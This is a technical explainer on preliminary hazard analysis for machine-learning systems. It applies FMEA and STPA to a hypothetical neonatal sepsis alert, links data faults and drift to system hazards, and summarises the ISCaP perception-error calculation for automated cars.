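# Preliminary hazard analysis for machine learning: linking data faults and model drift to system hazards with FMEA and STPA

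## Hazards, model errors and the two methods: the background

A preliminary hazard analysis (PHA) is an early safety study of a whole system. Analysts list the dangerous states the system could get into, judge how bad the consequences could be and set first safety requirements, all before engineers settle the design in detail. Some systems that need a PHA now contain a machine-learned model, which is software whose behaviour comes from examples rather than rules that a programmer wrote. Such a model makes some mistakes even when it works as intended. Its data may also have gaps or wrong answers in them, and its accuracy can fall after release. Two established methods carry the analysis further. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works up from the parts of a system to the harm, while System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) works down from the harm. Both methods require analysts to know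 what counts as a hazard, which is easy to get wrong with a learned model.

### Loss, hazard, failure and cause

A loss is an outcome that someone with a stake in the system wants to prevent. In safety work, losses are mostly deaths or injuries, but the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) also includes property damage, pollution, abandoned missions and leaked data.

A hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to a loss under some conditions. Leveson and Thomas illustrate the difference between a hazard and a loss with a nuclear power plant. A release of radioactive material may kill many people or nobody, depending on the wind and the distance to the nearest city. Engineers cannot control the wind, and perhaps not the city's location, but they can do something about the release. The release is therefore the hazard, and the deaths are the loss. The Department of Defense's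 *System Safety* (2012), the standard for American military projects, similarly defines a hazard as a condition that could lead to a "mishap", meaning an event that kills, injures or does damage.

A cause is anything that helps to bring about a hazard. Failures, in which a component does not do what it should, are only one kind of cause. Leveson and Thomas give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software had to shut down the descent engines at landing. Sensors on the legs signalled touchdown, but they also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers could have expected this, but nobody had included it in the software's requirements. The software shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface, and the spacecraft was lost even though every part had behaved as its designers specified.

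Leveson and Thomas suggest a simple form for writing a hazard, which names the system, then the unsafe condition, then the losses it can lead to. "Brake failure" and "operator is distracted" do not fit this form because each refers to only one part of the system. They are possible causes of a hazard. "The model misses a case" does not fit either, because it refers only to the model.

Some authors use the term "hazard" more loosely. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, give as an example a machine-learning system that "produces faulty information". That is defensible if the software is the whole system under study, but not if the system includes people who read the information and decide what to do, since faulty information is then one cause among several. Leveson and Thomas advise drawing the system boundary to include whatever the designers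 have some control over. For a hospital alert, that includes the software, who receives the alert, how staff respond and what other checks they make.

### The illustration: a sepsis alert

Late-onset sepsis is a severe infection that begins after the first few days of life, and preterm infants are especially vulnerable to it. In the example used here, a machine learning model on a hospital ward monitors each preterm infant's heart rate, breathing and other measurements, and alerts staff when the pattern resembles sepsis. The example is based on a published STPA case study of such an alert, but the figures below are invented.

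The ward has 100 infants with sepsis a year. The alert detects 80 of them, and staff treat all 80 in time. (The share of real cases that a model detects is its sensitivity, here 80%.) Of the 20 infants whom the alert misses, staff notice 70% unaided, which makes 14, and treat them in time as well. The remaining 6 go untreated in time:

100 × (1 − 0.80) × (1 − 0.70) = 6

There are two hazards:

- **H1:** an infant with sepsis is not treated in time.
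- **H2:** an infant without sepsis is given antibiotics.

Either hazard can lead to injury or death. The danger from H2 is less obvious, but antibiotics have side effects that can be serious in a very small infant.

The model misses 20 infections a year. A nurse or doctor catches 14 of them anyway, and the error does no harm. Nobody catches the other 6, which puts the ward in state H1. H1 does not always lead to a loss, because some infants recover even when staff treat the infection late. A missed detection is therefore two steps away from a death, and each step depends on something outside the model. With the same model, H1 could occur anywhere from never, on a ward where staff notice every missed case, to 20 times a year, on a ward where they notice none. The model's sensitivity is 80% on all of these wards, so sensitivity alone is not enough to judge how dangerous the alert is.

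The 70% figure is open to some doubt. It is the share that staff notice among the infants the alert misses, and these may well be the infants with the faintest signs, whom people also find hard to spot. A hospital that used its staff's overall rate of recognising sepsis in the formula would probably get too optimistic a result. The share can also fall without any change in the model, for instance if nurses come to rely on the alert and look less closely.

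A missed detection may not be a failure. If the hospital bought an alert with a specified sensitivity of 80%, the alert meets its specification when it misses 20 of every 100 true cases. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats it as a basic fact that learned components that sense their surroundings will never be perfect, and that the design of the surrounding system has to allow for that.

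### The life of a model, and where faults enter

A team building such a model collects and labels data, then trains, tests, releases and monitors the model. Data faults, meaning defects in the training, test or live data, can enter at nearly every stage.

**Collection.** The team gathers past records of infants with and without sepsis. These records serve as the specification, which in ordinary software is a written document. The National Academies point out that a learned component is specified by its training examples, and that this specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect every combination of inputs. A missing group of patients is therefore a missing requirement. If the records come from a hospital that sends its smallest infants elsewhere, nothing in the files will look wrong. The gap shows only when someone compares the data with the operating conditions, meaning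 the people, places, equipment and circumstances the system is designed for.

A model may also perform badly for a group of infants that is in the training data but makes up only a small share of it. Training normally minimises the average error over all examples, and a model can achieve a low average by doing well on common cases and badly on rare ones.

Labelling means recording whether each past infant had sepsis and, if so, when it began. A labelling error is a mistake in that record. For example, a blood test can miss an infection, so the infant is recorded as not having sepsis. Or the record may date the illness from the hour when a doctor ordered antibiotics, although the signs began much earlier. If such errors are in the training data, the model learns the wrong thing. If they are in the test data, they distort the measured performance, because a correct alert for a mislabelled infant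 is counted as a false alarm.

**Training.** The model learns whatever patterns separate the two groups in the data, including accidental ones. The National Academies describe an image classifier that was meant to tell bears from dogs but treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. A sepsis model could do something similar with laboratory orders. If doctors order a certain test only when they already suspect an infection, the order itself strongly predicts sepsis. The model would score highly, but it would alert staff to infections they already suspected.

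To test the model, the team measures its errors on examples kept out of training. If these examples come from the same hospital as the training data, they usually have the same gaps, so the test cannot reveal those gaps. This is one reason the National Academies want a separate team, with its own data requirements, to do the testing.

After release, the hospital uses the model on patients who may differ from those in the training records. The National Academies call this mismatch distribution shift, and give the example of a medical imaging model trained at a university hospital and then installed at one that treats military veterans or people from rural areas. Such a mismatch exists from the first day, and better data could have prevented it. Drift develops after release, in a model that may have been adequate at first. Monitoring gives the hospital a chance to detect it.

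### Two kinds of drift

The model receives inputs *x*, and *y* is the right answer. A change in how often each kind of input occurs, *p(x)*, is usually called covariate shift if the probability of each answer given the input, *p(y|x)*, stays the same. A change in *p(y|x)* is usually called concept drift. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, list both, along with missing data and wrong labels, among the causes that an FMEA of an AI system should consider.

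If the ward starts to admit smaller infants than before, their measurements will fall in a different range, but a given set of readings will still indicate the same risk of sepsis. This is called covariate shift. How much it harms the model's predictions depends on the training data, and it may not harm them at all if the data included many small infants.

Suppose a new strain of bacteria with milder early signs reaches the ward. Readings that used to come almost entirely from healthy infants now sometimes come from infected ones, which is an example of concept drift. The model gives the same answer to the same input as last year, but that answer is wrong more often. Because sepsis is uncommon, the ward's readings as a whole look much as they did before. Monitoring the inputs would reveal the first change but could easily miss this one, which shows up only when someone compares the alerts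 with confirmed diagnoses.

The distinction between the two is less firm than the notation suggests, because it depends on what the model receives. For example, suppose a new drug speeds up the heart. If the model's inputs include each infant's drug record, the drug's arrival is a change in inputs; otherwise, it changes what a fast heart rate indicates. Both kinds of change often happen together.

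### FMEA and STPA

In an FMEA, the analyst lists every component, or every step of a process, and asks how each could fail. Each way of failing is a failure mode. The analyst then traces its local effect, its effect at the next higher level and its end effect on the whole, to use the terms in the Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980). Many versions also rate each failure mode for severity, for how often it occurs and for how hard it is to detect. Analysts multiply the three ratings to get a risk priority number, which they use to decide what to deal with first. IEEE's *Failure Mode And Effect Analysis (FMEA)* traces the method to the American military in the 1940s and its first formal document to 1949. The Reliability Analysis Center's *Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1993) credits NASA, founded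 in 1958, with a variant that adds a ranking by criticality. Barsalou (2024), in *75 Years of FMEAs*, settles on 1949 but notes that the literature disagrees about both the year and the inventor. The method was designed for hardware, and the 1980 standard states that it does not apply to software. Applying FMEA to a learned model therefore takes some adaptation, for example by treating the steps of the model's development as the parts that can fail.

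STPA is much younger than FMEA. It is based on STAMP, an account of accidents that Nancy Leveson set out in a 2012 book and that treats safety as a matter of control more than of preventing failures. The analyst first names the losses and hazards, then models who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller gets. The analyst then asks whether each command or decision would lead to a hazard if it were missing, given in the wrong situation, too early or too late, or if it lasted too long or stopped too soon. The cases that would lead to a hazard are called unsafe control actions. Finally, the analyst writes loss scenarios that describe how each unsafe control action could come about. For the sepsis alert, one unsafe control action would be that a doctor does not order antibiotics for an infant who has sepsis. The scenarios behind it might include a missed detection,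 but also a correct alert that reached a nurse in the middle of another emergency. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) asked 30 practitioners in the machine-learning industry about both methods. They stress that STPA, unlike FMEA, does not address the likelihood of risks.

### What a preliminary hazard analysis adds

A PHA comes before either method. According to ASEMS's *Preliminary Hazard Identification and Analysis* (2022), guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence, a PHA should answer the question "What Hazards and Accidents might affect this system and how could they ..." The guidance recommends doing this as early in a project as possible, because hazards found late are harder to remove, and treats the result as the starting point for later hazard analysis. Under the American standard of 2012, whose current edition is the Air Force's *Standard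 Practice System Safety* (2023), a PHA must also include an initial severity and probability rating for each hazard and propose ways to reduce the risk.

FMEA gains the most from this. An analyst who works upward from a labelling error will soon arrive at "the model becomes less accurate" and may be tempted to stop there. The analyst can't judge how severe that effect is without following the chain to a missed detection, to H1 and to the possible death of an infant. The PHA lists H1 and its severity.

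STPA benefits less from a prior PHA, because its first step is already to identify losses and hazards, and a team that has done a PHA properly has done most of that step. Beyond this, the PHA adds only severity and probability ratings. STPA can proceed without them, but a hospital with a limited budget will want at least the severities when it decides which loss scenarios to tackle first.

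## Carrying out the preliminary hazard analysis

A PHA takes six steps. The team draws the system boundary, lists the stakeholders and what they could lose, writes the hazards, rates their severity, turns each hazard into a safety requirement, and records its assumptions. For the sepsis alert, most of these steps depend on knowledge of the ward, so data scientists can't do them alone. The team would need at least a doctor and a nurse who work there.

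### Boundary, losses and hazards

The system boundary includes the alert, the staff who respond to it, the bedside monitors and the laboratory that tests blood samples, because the hospital can change all of these. How fast an infection spreads through a particular infant is outside the hospital's control, so it belongs to the environment.

Leveson and Thomas suggest identifying losses by starting from what each stakeholder values. Parents want their child to live and be healthy, which gives two losses: an infant dies (L1), or an infant is injured (L2). False alarms could also take up nurses' time, and needless antibiotics could harm future patients by helping resistant bacteria spread. A team may exclude such losses, but it should record which ones. Here the team excludes both, because the hospital has a separate policy on antibiotic resistance and lost time matters to this analysis only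 if it leads to L1 or L2.

The next step is to identify the hazards, and Leveson and Thomas give three tests for them. By definition, a hazard must be a state of the system, and it must lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. It must also be a state that the designers want to prevent, which is easy to forget. An aircraft in flight can crash, but being in flight is not a hazard because aircraft are built to fly. Similarly, "a preterm infant is on the ward" may precede a death without being a hazard.

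They also warn against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, because the hazard has to define what unsafe means. H1, "an infant with sepsis is not treated in time", has a milder form of this problem. "In time" has no definite meaning until the doctors choose a number of hours and decide when those hours start. They could start at the first signs of illness or when a nurse first suspects sepsis, and the choice affects how many infants count towards H1.

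Leveson and Thomas suggest merging entries if the list grows beyond about seven to ten hazards. The sepsis alert has only two.

### Severity and probability

The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012) has four severity categories. "Catastrophic" covers death and permanent total disability. "Critical" covers permanent partial disability, or injuries that may put at least three people in hospital. "Marginal" covers injuries that cause at least one lost workday, and "negligible" covers those that cause none. Lost workdays can't be used to grade harm to preterm infants, and neither can hospital admission, since the infants are already in hospital. The standard allows a project to adapt the definitions with formal approval, so a hospital could define marginal harm as harm that prolongs the infant's stay.

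H1 can kill, so it is catastrophic. H2, needless antibiotics, is harder to rate. It is also catastrophic under a literal reading of the standard, because a death is possible, but then both hazards get the same rating. Many teams instead rate the worst outcome they find credible. The doctors in this example rate H2 critical because they consider lasting injury credible but death from one needless course of antibiotics too unlikely to set the rating. Another hospital might disagree, which is a good reason to record the reasoning.

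Under the standard, probability refers to the loss and not to the hazard. H1 occurs six times a year, but most of those six infants may survive. Suppose, purely for the arithmetic, that one in 20 dies because of the delay:

6 × 1/20 = 0.3 deaths a year, or 3 in ten years

That fits the standard's category "probable", for events that "will occur several times in the life of an item". The standard rates a catastrophic and probable loss as a high risk. It gives the same rating to a catastrophic loss that is only "occasional", so the rating does not depend heavily on the guess of one in 20. The rating drops to "serious" only if the loss is "remote", meaning unlikely but possible.

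Software gets an additional rating, which combines the severity of the hazard with how much control the software has. Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021), in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, apply this rating to learned models, using a fictional pair of robots that deliver dangerous packages. Delivery to the wrong person counts as catastrophic. If the software that could cause this acts autonomously or semi-autonomously, it needs the most rigorous checks, including analysis of the code itself. They expect that to be impossible for most learned functions, so they recommend reducing the software's autonomy until a less demanding category applies.

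The alert can also have this problem even though it only informs people, because how much control it has in practice depends on how they use it. Nurses who examine every infant on a schedule are an independent check, but if they wait for the alarm, the alert largely determines who gets examined.

### Requirements and assumptions

Leveson and Thomas derive a safety requirement by inverting the hazard. H1 becomes R1, which requires staff to treat every infant with sepsis within the time limit. Leveson and Thomas also add a second kind of requirement, for cases where the hazard occurs anyway. For H1, it requires staff to discover an overdue infection and treat it at once. Neither kind should name a solution. "The model must detect 95% of infections" would be a poor requirement at this stage, because it rules out other ways of getting infants treated in time, such as more frequent examinations.

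Inverting H2 gives the requirement "No infant without sepsis may receive antibiotics", which would forbid doctors to treat on suspicion. Waiting for a blood test result could break R1, so the two requirements conflict, as they do for almost any alert. The team therefore has to write a weaker R2, under which doctors give antibiotics only on clinical grounds beyond the alert itself, and put more emphasis on requiring doctors to stop the antibiotics once they can rule out infection. Whoever later sets the model's alarm threshold will base the compromise on the severities of H1 and H2.

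The PHA also proposes initial measures against each hazard. The Department of Defense ranks measures by how effective they tend to be. Removing the hazard through design comes first, followed by design changes that reduce the risk, engineered safety features, warning devices and, last, procedures and training. The sepsis alert is a warning device, which ranks fourth, so a team that follows the ranking has to consider what else the hospital could do about sepsis before it builds a model. For example, taking out intravenous lines earlier prevents some infections.

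The last step is to record assumptions. For a learned model, the most important ones concern the operating conditions (which infants, which monitors, how many nurses at night) and human backup. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, warn that people who supervise automated systems are often ineffective because they come to depend on the automation, tire of alarms, misread what the system is doing or lose skills they no longer practise. The 70% figure is therefore an assumption that the hospital needs to check before release and regularly afterwards. If it fell to 50%, H1 would occur ten times a year instead of six.

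### Why the analysis comes before data collection

Training data serve as the specification of a learned model, so a team that collects data first has specified the model before asking what could go wrong. Sometimes the team can't fix the data later. For example, if the doctors decide that the clock for R1 starts at the first signs of illness, the records must show when those signs began. If the team has already gathered thousands of records that give only the hour when a doctor ordered antibiotics, it may have to search the nurses' notes for the earlier time, which is possible only if the hospital kept them. The team also needs the recorded operating conditions before it collects data, because they determine which infants the data must include.

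A PHA may also change the model's purpose, or show that the hospital should spend the money on something else. Reaching such a conclusion before data collection wastes little work, and the hospital will find it easier to accept then than after a year of collecting data.

Analysts can write the first list of hazards before looking at the data, although they can't foresee every hazard that way. Leveson and Thomas expect later steps to uncover new hazards, and analysts should revise the list when that happens.

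The ML FMEA, a version of FMEA for the process of developing a model, has changed in this direction. *Introducing The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) divided that process into eleven steps, the first of which was to collect requests for data. A clear definition of the problem appeared only as a remedy for incomplete requests. *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) added a "Step Zero" before these, in which the team defines the problem and analyses the hazards of the whole system. The paper illustrates this step with an autonomous vehicle and a humanoid robot, though two illustrations can't measure how much it helps. Still, the change came from people who had been using the method and concluded that it started too late.

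### The forms it takes in different industries

The American military PHA is the broadest. The Department of Defense requires analysts to consider about twenty possible contributors to an accident, including energy sources, interfaces, purchased components, the operating environment and human error, and to use accident records from similar systems where they can. For software, they must consider commands that are missing, unintended, badly timed or of the wrong magnitude. STPA does something similar in a later step. According to *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025), the military standard gives little detail on which measures suit which level of risk.

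In aviation's functional hazard assessment, the analyst lists what the aircraft has to do, such as slowing down on the runway, and asks what would happen in each phase of flight if that function failed or operated when it should not. The answer often depends on whether the crew know about the failure. It also matters on the ward whether nurses know. If the alert's screen goes blank, they will watch the infants more closely, but if the screen looks normal while the model receives no new data, they won't. For large passenger aircraft, a catastrophic failure should have a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. A model that misses one case in five falls far short of this, so designers would have to make sure that no single miss could cause a catastrophe.

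The aviation form starts from functions that fail, which is its weakness. An analysis of technical failures alone may leave out a pilot who flies a working aircraft into a mountain, an example Leveson and Thomas give.

Carmakers carry out a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), which the German car industry's association lists separately from FMEA in its guide to choosing a method (VDA, 2025). Under ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, analysts rate each hazardous event for severity (up to S3), exposure (up to E4) and controllability (up to C3). Exposure is how often the vehicle is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous, and controllability is how likely the driver or others are to avoid the harm. The sum of the three ratings in effect determines the safety level. A total of 10 (S3, E4 and C3) gives D, the strictest level, and each point less lowers the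 level by one, down to A at 7.

Controllability is the part most useful to a hospital because it includes human backup in the rating. It is also strict, giving the worst rating, C3, to any situation in which fewer than 90% of drivers could usually avoid the harm. If the ward's staff are treated like drivers, their 70% puts them in that class, so having them as a backup does not improve the alert's rating. With 100 infected infants a year, about two a week, exposure would also be high.

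But a HARA under ISO 26262 might not include H1. That standard ties a hazard to a malfunction, as Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues point out in *AI Hazard Management* (2023), and an alert that meets its specification can still miss an infant. The car industry had the same problem with automated driving and added another standard, ISO 21448, for functions that work as designed but are not good enough.

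The first step of STPA avoids this problem because its hazards are the same whether the cause is a broken part, a bad requirement or a tired nurse. Stakeholders can rank the losses instead of rating severity, and each hazard then gets its priority from the losses it can lead to. For the sepsis alert, this would give H1 and H2 the same priority, because both lead to the same two losses. A hospital can reasonably combine the forms. In the table at the end of this section, the hazards follow STPA, and the ratings and measures follow the military standard.

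### A long list from a language model

Listing stakeholders and hazards is tedious, but a language model can do it quickly. Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to analyse an app that recommends hiking trails through a chatbot. They identified 20 stakeholders, including local businesses and the organisations that maintain the trails. They derived 145 losses from these stakeholders, then 1,159 candidate hazards from the losses. Going through all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. They then merged the candidates into 50 hazards with the model's help, with people deciding how fine the distinctions should be.

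Fifty entries is still at least five times the number Leveson and Thomas recommend. The list is long partly because Hong and colleagues deliberately counted much milder losses than usual, such as a lack of personalisation, and partly because some entries are not hazards under the three tests.

H24 on the list, "System recommends trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions," mostly qualifies as a system hazard because it describes something the whole system does, and a hiker could die as a result. It would be better as two entries, since damage to nature and danger to hikers are different losses. It also doesn't specify which conditions count as hazardous.

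H39, the lack of a central dashboard or repository for monitoring performance and user feedback, is a missing safeguard. Whether the app has a dashboard does not determine whether it sends people up flooded trails. Inverting the entry gives the requirement that the system must have a dashboard, which is a solution, and the researchers went on to design one. They then found that their monitoring plan was naive, because nothing in it ensured that an operator would look at the dashboard regularly or keep responding to its notifications. If the hazard had been "the app keeps recommending trails on outdated information", the need for someone to notice and act would have been clear from the start.

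H48, the lack of a way for users to withdraw consent or see their data, is also a missing feature as written, but it becomes a hazard when phrased as a state, such as "the app uses the data of someone who no longer agrees to it".

The researchers designed safeguards for three of the 50 hazards: H39, H48 and one about poor personalisation. They left out H24, the one that could kill someone. They were free to choose any hazards because they were illustrating a method, but a severity rating would have ranked H24 first.

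Hong and colleagues' work is a position paper with one example. They did not compare their list with one made by experienced analysts, so the large numbers are evidence of breadth but little evidence of quality. They acknowledge that the analysis quickly became unmanageable, that developers still have to judge severity, and that people without safety training may do a more superficial job with a language model's help. Language models have improved a great deal since GPT-4o, and a current one could probably remove entries like H39 if its instructions included the three tests. For now, the approach is probably most useful at the start of the analysis, when missing a stakeholder is a bigger problem than listing an unnecessary one.

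### Is biased training data a hazard?

Schnitzer and colleagues use the word "hazard" differently. Their "AI hazard" is an underlying cause that keeps an AI system from doing what its designers intend. They list 24, including incorrect labels, insufficient data representation, data drift and concept drift, as well as poor documentation and an inappropriate degree of automation. Glenn Carter and colleagues use the word similarly in the Journal of System Safety's *Assessing the Safety of Intelligent Systems* (2023), where they propose a "data hazard analysis" of training sets.

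The usage has some support in ISO/IEC Guide 51, which sets out general terms for safety standards. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, which can include a wrong label. The list is also practical because a data scientist can use it on the first day of a project, before anyone has defined the system. For each entry, Schnitzer and colleagues note the stage of development at which it arises, whether a team can measure it or must rely on judgement, and whether it concerns the software or its wider use, which helps determine who should deal with it.

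The list's main omission is severity. It includes wrong labels whether the model recommends hiking trails or detects sepsis, and a team cannot judge from the labels alone how serious the harm could be. Schnitzer and colleagues write that a missed case may be worse in medicine than in recruitment, and that the limits a team accepts should reflect this. To set those limits, the team needs an account of the consequences from another source.

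Their own case study concerns a model that detects a type of electrical fault in power grids. Such faults can start wildfires and are hard to find, even for experts. In four hours of interviews, they applied four of the 24 entries to the project. They kept data drift, because grids differ in location and climate, and proposed regularly comparing live data with training data. They dismissed discriminatory bias, perhaps too quickly, because the data consist only of voltage and current. If the model worked less well on older power lines, and poorer districts had more of them, the people there would face a greater risk of fire. A PHA would have started with "a dangerous fault stays in the grid" and with the residents as stakeholders, and might have revealed this possibility.

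The narrower usage also has a drawback. A data scientist cannot tell from "An infant with sepsis is not treated in time" which records to check, so someone has to connect the hazard to the records. In the military standard's terms, the 24 entries that Schnitzer and colleagues list are "causal factors", meaning mechanisms that trigger a hazard. Treated that way, they make a useful checklist. Each entry gets its severity from the hazard it can lead to, and an entry that leads to none can wait.

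### The completed table for the sepsis alert

The ratings below are illustrative and have no clinical authority. The probability for H2 is provisional because the team does not yet know how many false alarms to expect. The causes are only a first list for later analysis.

| | H1 | H2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Hazard** | An infant with sepsis is not treated in time | An infant without sepsis is given antibiotics |
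| **Losses** | Death (L1), injury (L2) | Death (L1), injury (L2) |
| **Severity** | Catastrophic | Critical: lasting injury is the worst credible outcome |
| **Initial probability of the loss** | Probable: H1 occurs 6 times a year, and a small share of the infants die | Occasional: the doctors' provisional judgement |
| **Initial risk** | High | Serious |
| **Possible causes** | The model misses the infection; the alert comes late or reaches nobody; staff are busy or have come to rely on the alert | The model gives a false alarm; a doctor treats on the alert alone; a blood sample is contaminated |
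| **Safety requirement** | Staff treat every infant with sepsis within the time limit | Doctors start antibiotics only on clinical grounds beyond the alert itself |
| **If the hazard occurs anyway** | Staff discover the overdue infection and treat it at once | Doctors stop the antibiotics once they can rule out infection |
| **First measures** | Remove intravenous lines earlier; examine every infant on a schedule, whatever the alert shows; make it obvious when the model has no live data | Examine the infant and take a blood sample before treatment; set a time for reviewing each course |
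| **Assumptions to check** | 100 infected infants a year; sensitivity of 80%; staff notice 70% of missed cases; the doctors have fixed the time limit and when it starts | A doctor is available to examine the infant at any hour; the laboratory reports results promptly |

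## Tracing a hazard to the model errors that can cause it

The table for the sepsis alert lists "the model misses the infection" as one possible cause of H1. That entry is too vague to test a model against, because it doesn't specify how many misses the ward can tolerate or what else has to go wrong before a miss leaves an infant untreated. For each hazard, the team therefore has to ask which model outputs could cause it, and in which circumstances.

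Circumstances matter because errors that count equally in an ordinary accuracy score can differ greatly in their effects. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson et al., 2021) gives the example of speed signs. A car that reads a 40 mph sign as 30 mph drives too slowly, but one that reads it as 70 mph may kill someone.

A classification FMEA treats each confusion between two classes as a failure mode and traces it to its effect. Rick Salay and two co-authors applied FMEA to a classification model in 2019, with a case study from automated driving. Schmitt and colleagues list that work among the forerunners of their own method. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) uses FMEA to rank mistakes such as reading 60 km/h as 120 km/h. Because this kind of analysis starts from wrong answers, usually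 one at a time, it can overlook right answers that cause harm and errors that are dangerous only when they persist.

### When a correct output is dangerous

*Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) classifies a model's hazardous outputs in two ways. An output is accurate if it lies within a set margin of the best possible answer, and in error otherwise. It is expected if the model is performing in use as it did in testing, and unexpected otherwise. Combining the two gives four "hazard contribution modes", or ways a model's output can push the whole system into a hazardous state.

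An accurate output can still be hazardous. Developers choose the margin of error within which an output counts as accurate, but the safe margin depends on the rest of the system and may be tighter.

**Expected and accurate.** A car keeps to its lane using a model that finds lane markings and estimates their distance. At some roadworks, the old markings are still faintly visible. The model accurately locates them and measures their distance, and the car follows them into the neighbouring lane. The developers had not included temporary or removed markings in the training data.

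An expected output with error can occur in the same car on an ordinary road. Small errors from the sensors, their placement and the image processing add up, so the model places the lane boundary farther away than it is and the car drifts across it.

**Unexpected and accurate.** An unmanned aircraft has learned to avoid collisions by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward). In some situations, banking left earns the highest reward. Another aircraft then appears head-on at short range. The rules of the air require both aircraft to bank right. If the other aircraft's human pilot does so and the unmanned aircraft banks left, both turn towards the same side and may collide.

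Smith and colleagues illustrate an unexpected output with error using a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background. The model had a good average detection rate in testing, but it misses this pedestrian and the car does not brake.

Whether an output counts as accurate in these examples depends on the labels or the reward. If the people who labelled the road images had marked removed lines as "not a lane", the output at the roadworks would have been an error. The aircraft's left turn is accurate only in that it maximises the reward. The classification is still useful because it shows where to look for a remedy. When an accurate output is hazardous, the labels or the reward do not reflect what the system needs, and fitting the model to them more closely will not make it safer.

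Smith and colleagues see little conceptual difference between expected and unexpected hazardous outputs, and use the distinction mainly to choose countermeasures. Better data and testing may prevent expected hazardous outputs, but the system also needs monitoring in use and some way to override or switch off the model in case of unexpected ones. They do not present the four modes as complete, and they intend them to be used alongside FMEA. Hazardous outputs and failure modes only partly overlap, because some failure modes are harmless and some hazardous outputs are not failures.

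Carmakers can miss such outputs if they decide too early which parts matter for safety. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) criticises the practice of excluding AI components from rigorous safety evaluation after an analysis of malfunctions rates them as not safety-critical.

On the ward, all four modes are possible:

| Output | Circumstance | Hazard | Mode |
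|---|---|---|---|
| No alert for an infected infant, one of the 20 misses the team expects each year | Staff do not notice the illness either | H1 | Expected, with error |
| A correct alert just before the time limit runs out | A doctor needs longer than that to examine the infant and start treatment | H1 | Expected, accurate |
| Several correct alerts within an hour, during an outbreak | One nurse is on duty | H1 | Unexpected, accurate |
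| No alert for most infected infants on a new type of monitor | Staff have come to rely on the alert | H1 | Unexpected, with error |
| A false alarm | A doctor treats on the alert alone | H2 | Expected, with error |

### ISCaP: from single errors to a crash

The table shows which outputs matter, but not how often the hospital can tolerate them. To work that out, the team needs a calculation that connects error rates to the hazard. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) developed one for automated cars in *The missing link*, called the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP). They found that earlier safety arguments made claims about the car's overall safety and about the performance of its perception components, but did little to connect them. One template gave a sample limit on crashes per million miles and a sample claim that a detector finds 87% of traffic lights, but did not show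 how to connect the two.

ISCaP is built on hazardous misperception patterns. Each pattern consists of a driving scenario in which a certain wrong action by the car would end in a crash, and the sequences of perception errors that would cause that action. In one example, the car is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. An error in a single frame (one image or scan from a sensor) usually does no harm, but the car turns too early if it fails to detect an approaching vehicle, or misjudges that vehicle's position or speed, for enough frames.

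For each pattern, the chance of a crash is a product of three factors:

P(crash) = P(scenario) × P(error pattern, given the scenario) × P(crash, given both)

The first factor is how often the risky situation arises, the second is how often the model then makes the dangerous errors, and the third is how often a crash follows. The team sets an upper bound on each factor, and multiplying the bounds gives an upper bound on crashes from that pattern. Replacing the model mainly affects the second factor. The team must also show separately that the error pattern is complete, meaning that no perception error outside it could cause a crash in that scenario. Salay and colleagues suggest a classification FMEA as one source of evidence for this.

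The total for the car is the sum over all patterns plus a residual for crashes that no pattern covers. They mention a possible basis for the residual, an American catalogue of crash scenarios that accounts for 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes and leaves 0.6% uncovered. That would work only if automated cars crash in the same ways as human drivers, which is doubtful.

Developers can't easily measure the second factor directly, because a good model rarely produces the whole pattern. Instead, they split it by conditions that make errors more likely, such as rain or poor light, and then estimate it from errors in single frames. They count only errors that belong to the pattern, so if the danger is a stopped car ahead, they ignore a missed cyclist elsewhere in the scene.

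#### The stopped car

Salay and colleagues worked through one pattern, in which a car travels at up to 40 km/h towards a stationary vehicle. The car's detector uses lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and processes ten frames a second. If it misses the vehicle for long enough, the car stops braking.

They used the physics of braking and a simulation to find that the shortest dangerous interruption lasts 0.48 seconds, or five frames. It begins when the car is 19.65 metres from the stationary vehicle and accelerating as hard as it can. The detector's output goes to a tracker, which keeps an object until the detector has missed it in nine consecutive frames. A crash therefore requires at least 9 + 5 = 14 missed frames. The longest approach takes 55 frames.

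They then measured how often the detector missed a vehicle directly ahead in KITTI, a public driving dataset from a German city. They treated scenes with more than ten objects within 40 metres as a separate condition because they expected more misses there.

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Share of frames with a miss | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| The same share with a 99% margin for sampling error | 6.7% | 11.0% |
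| Chance of at least 14 misses in 55 frames | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Upper bound on how common such scenes are | 97.3% | 4.3% |

Weighting the two chances by how common the scenes are gives the second factor:

(0.973 × 1.15 × 10⁻⁵) + (0.043 × 2.06 × 10⁻³) ≈ 9.98 × 10⁻⁵

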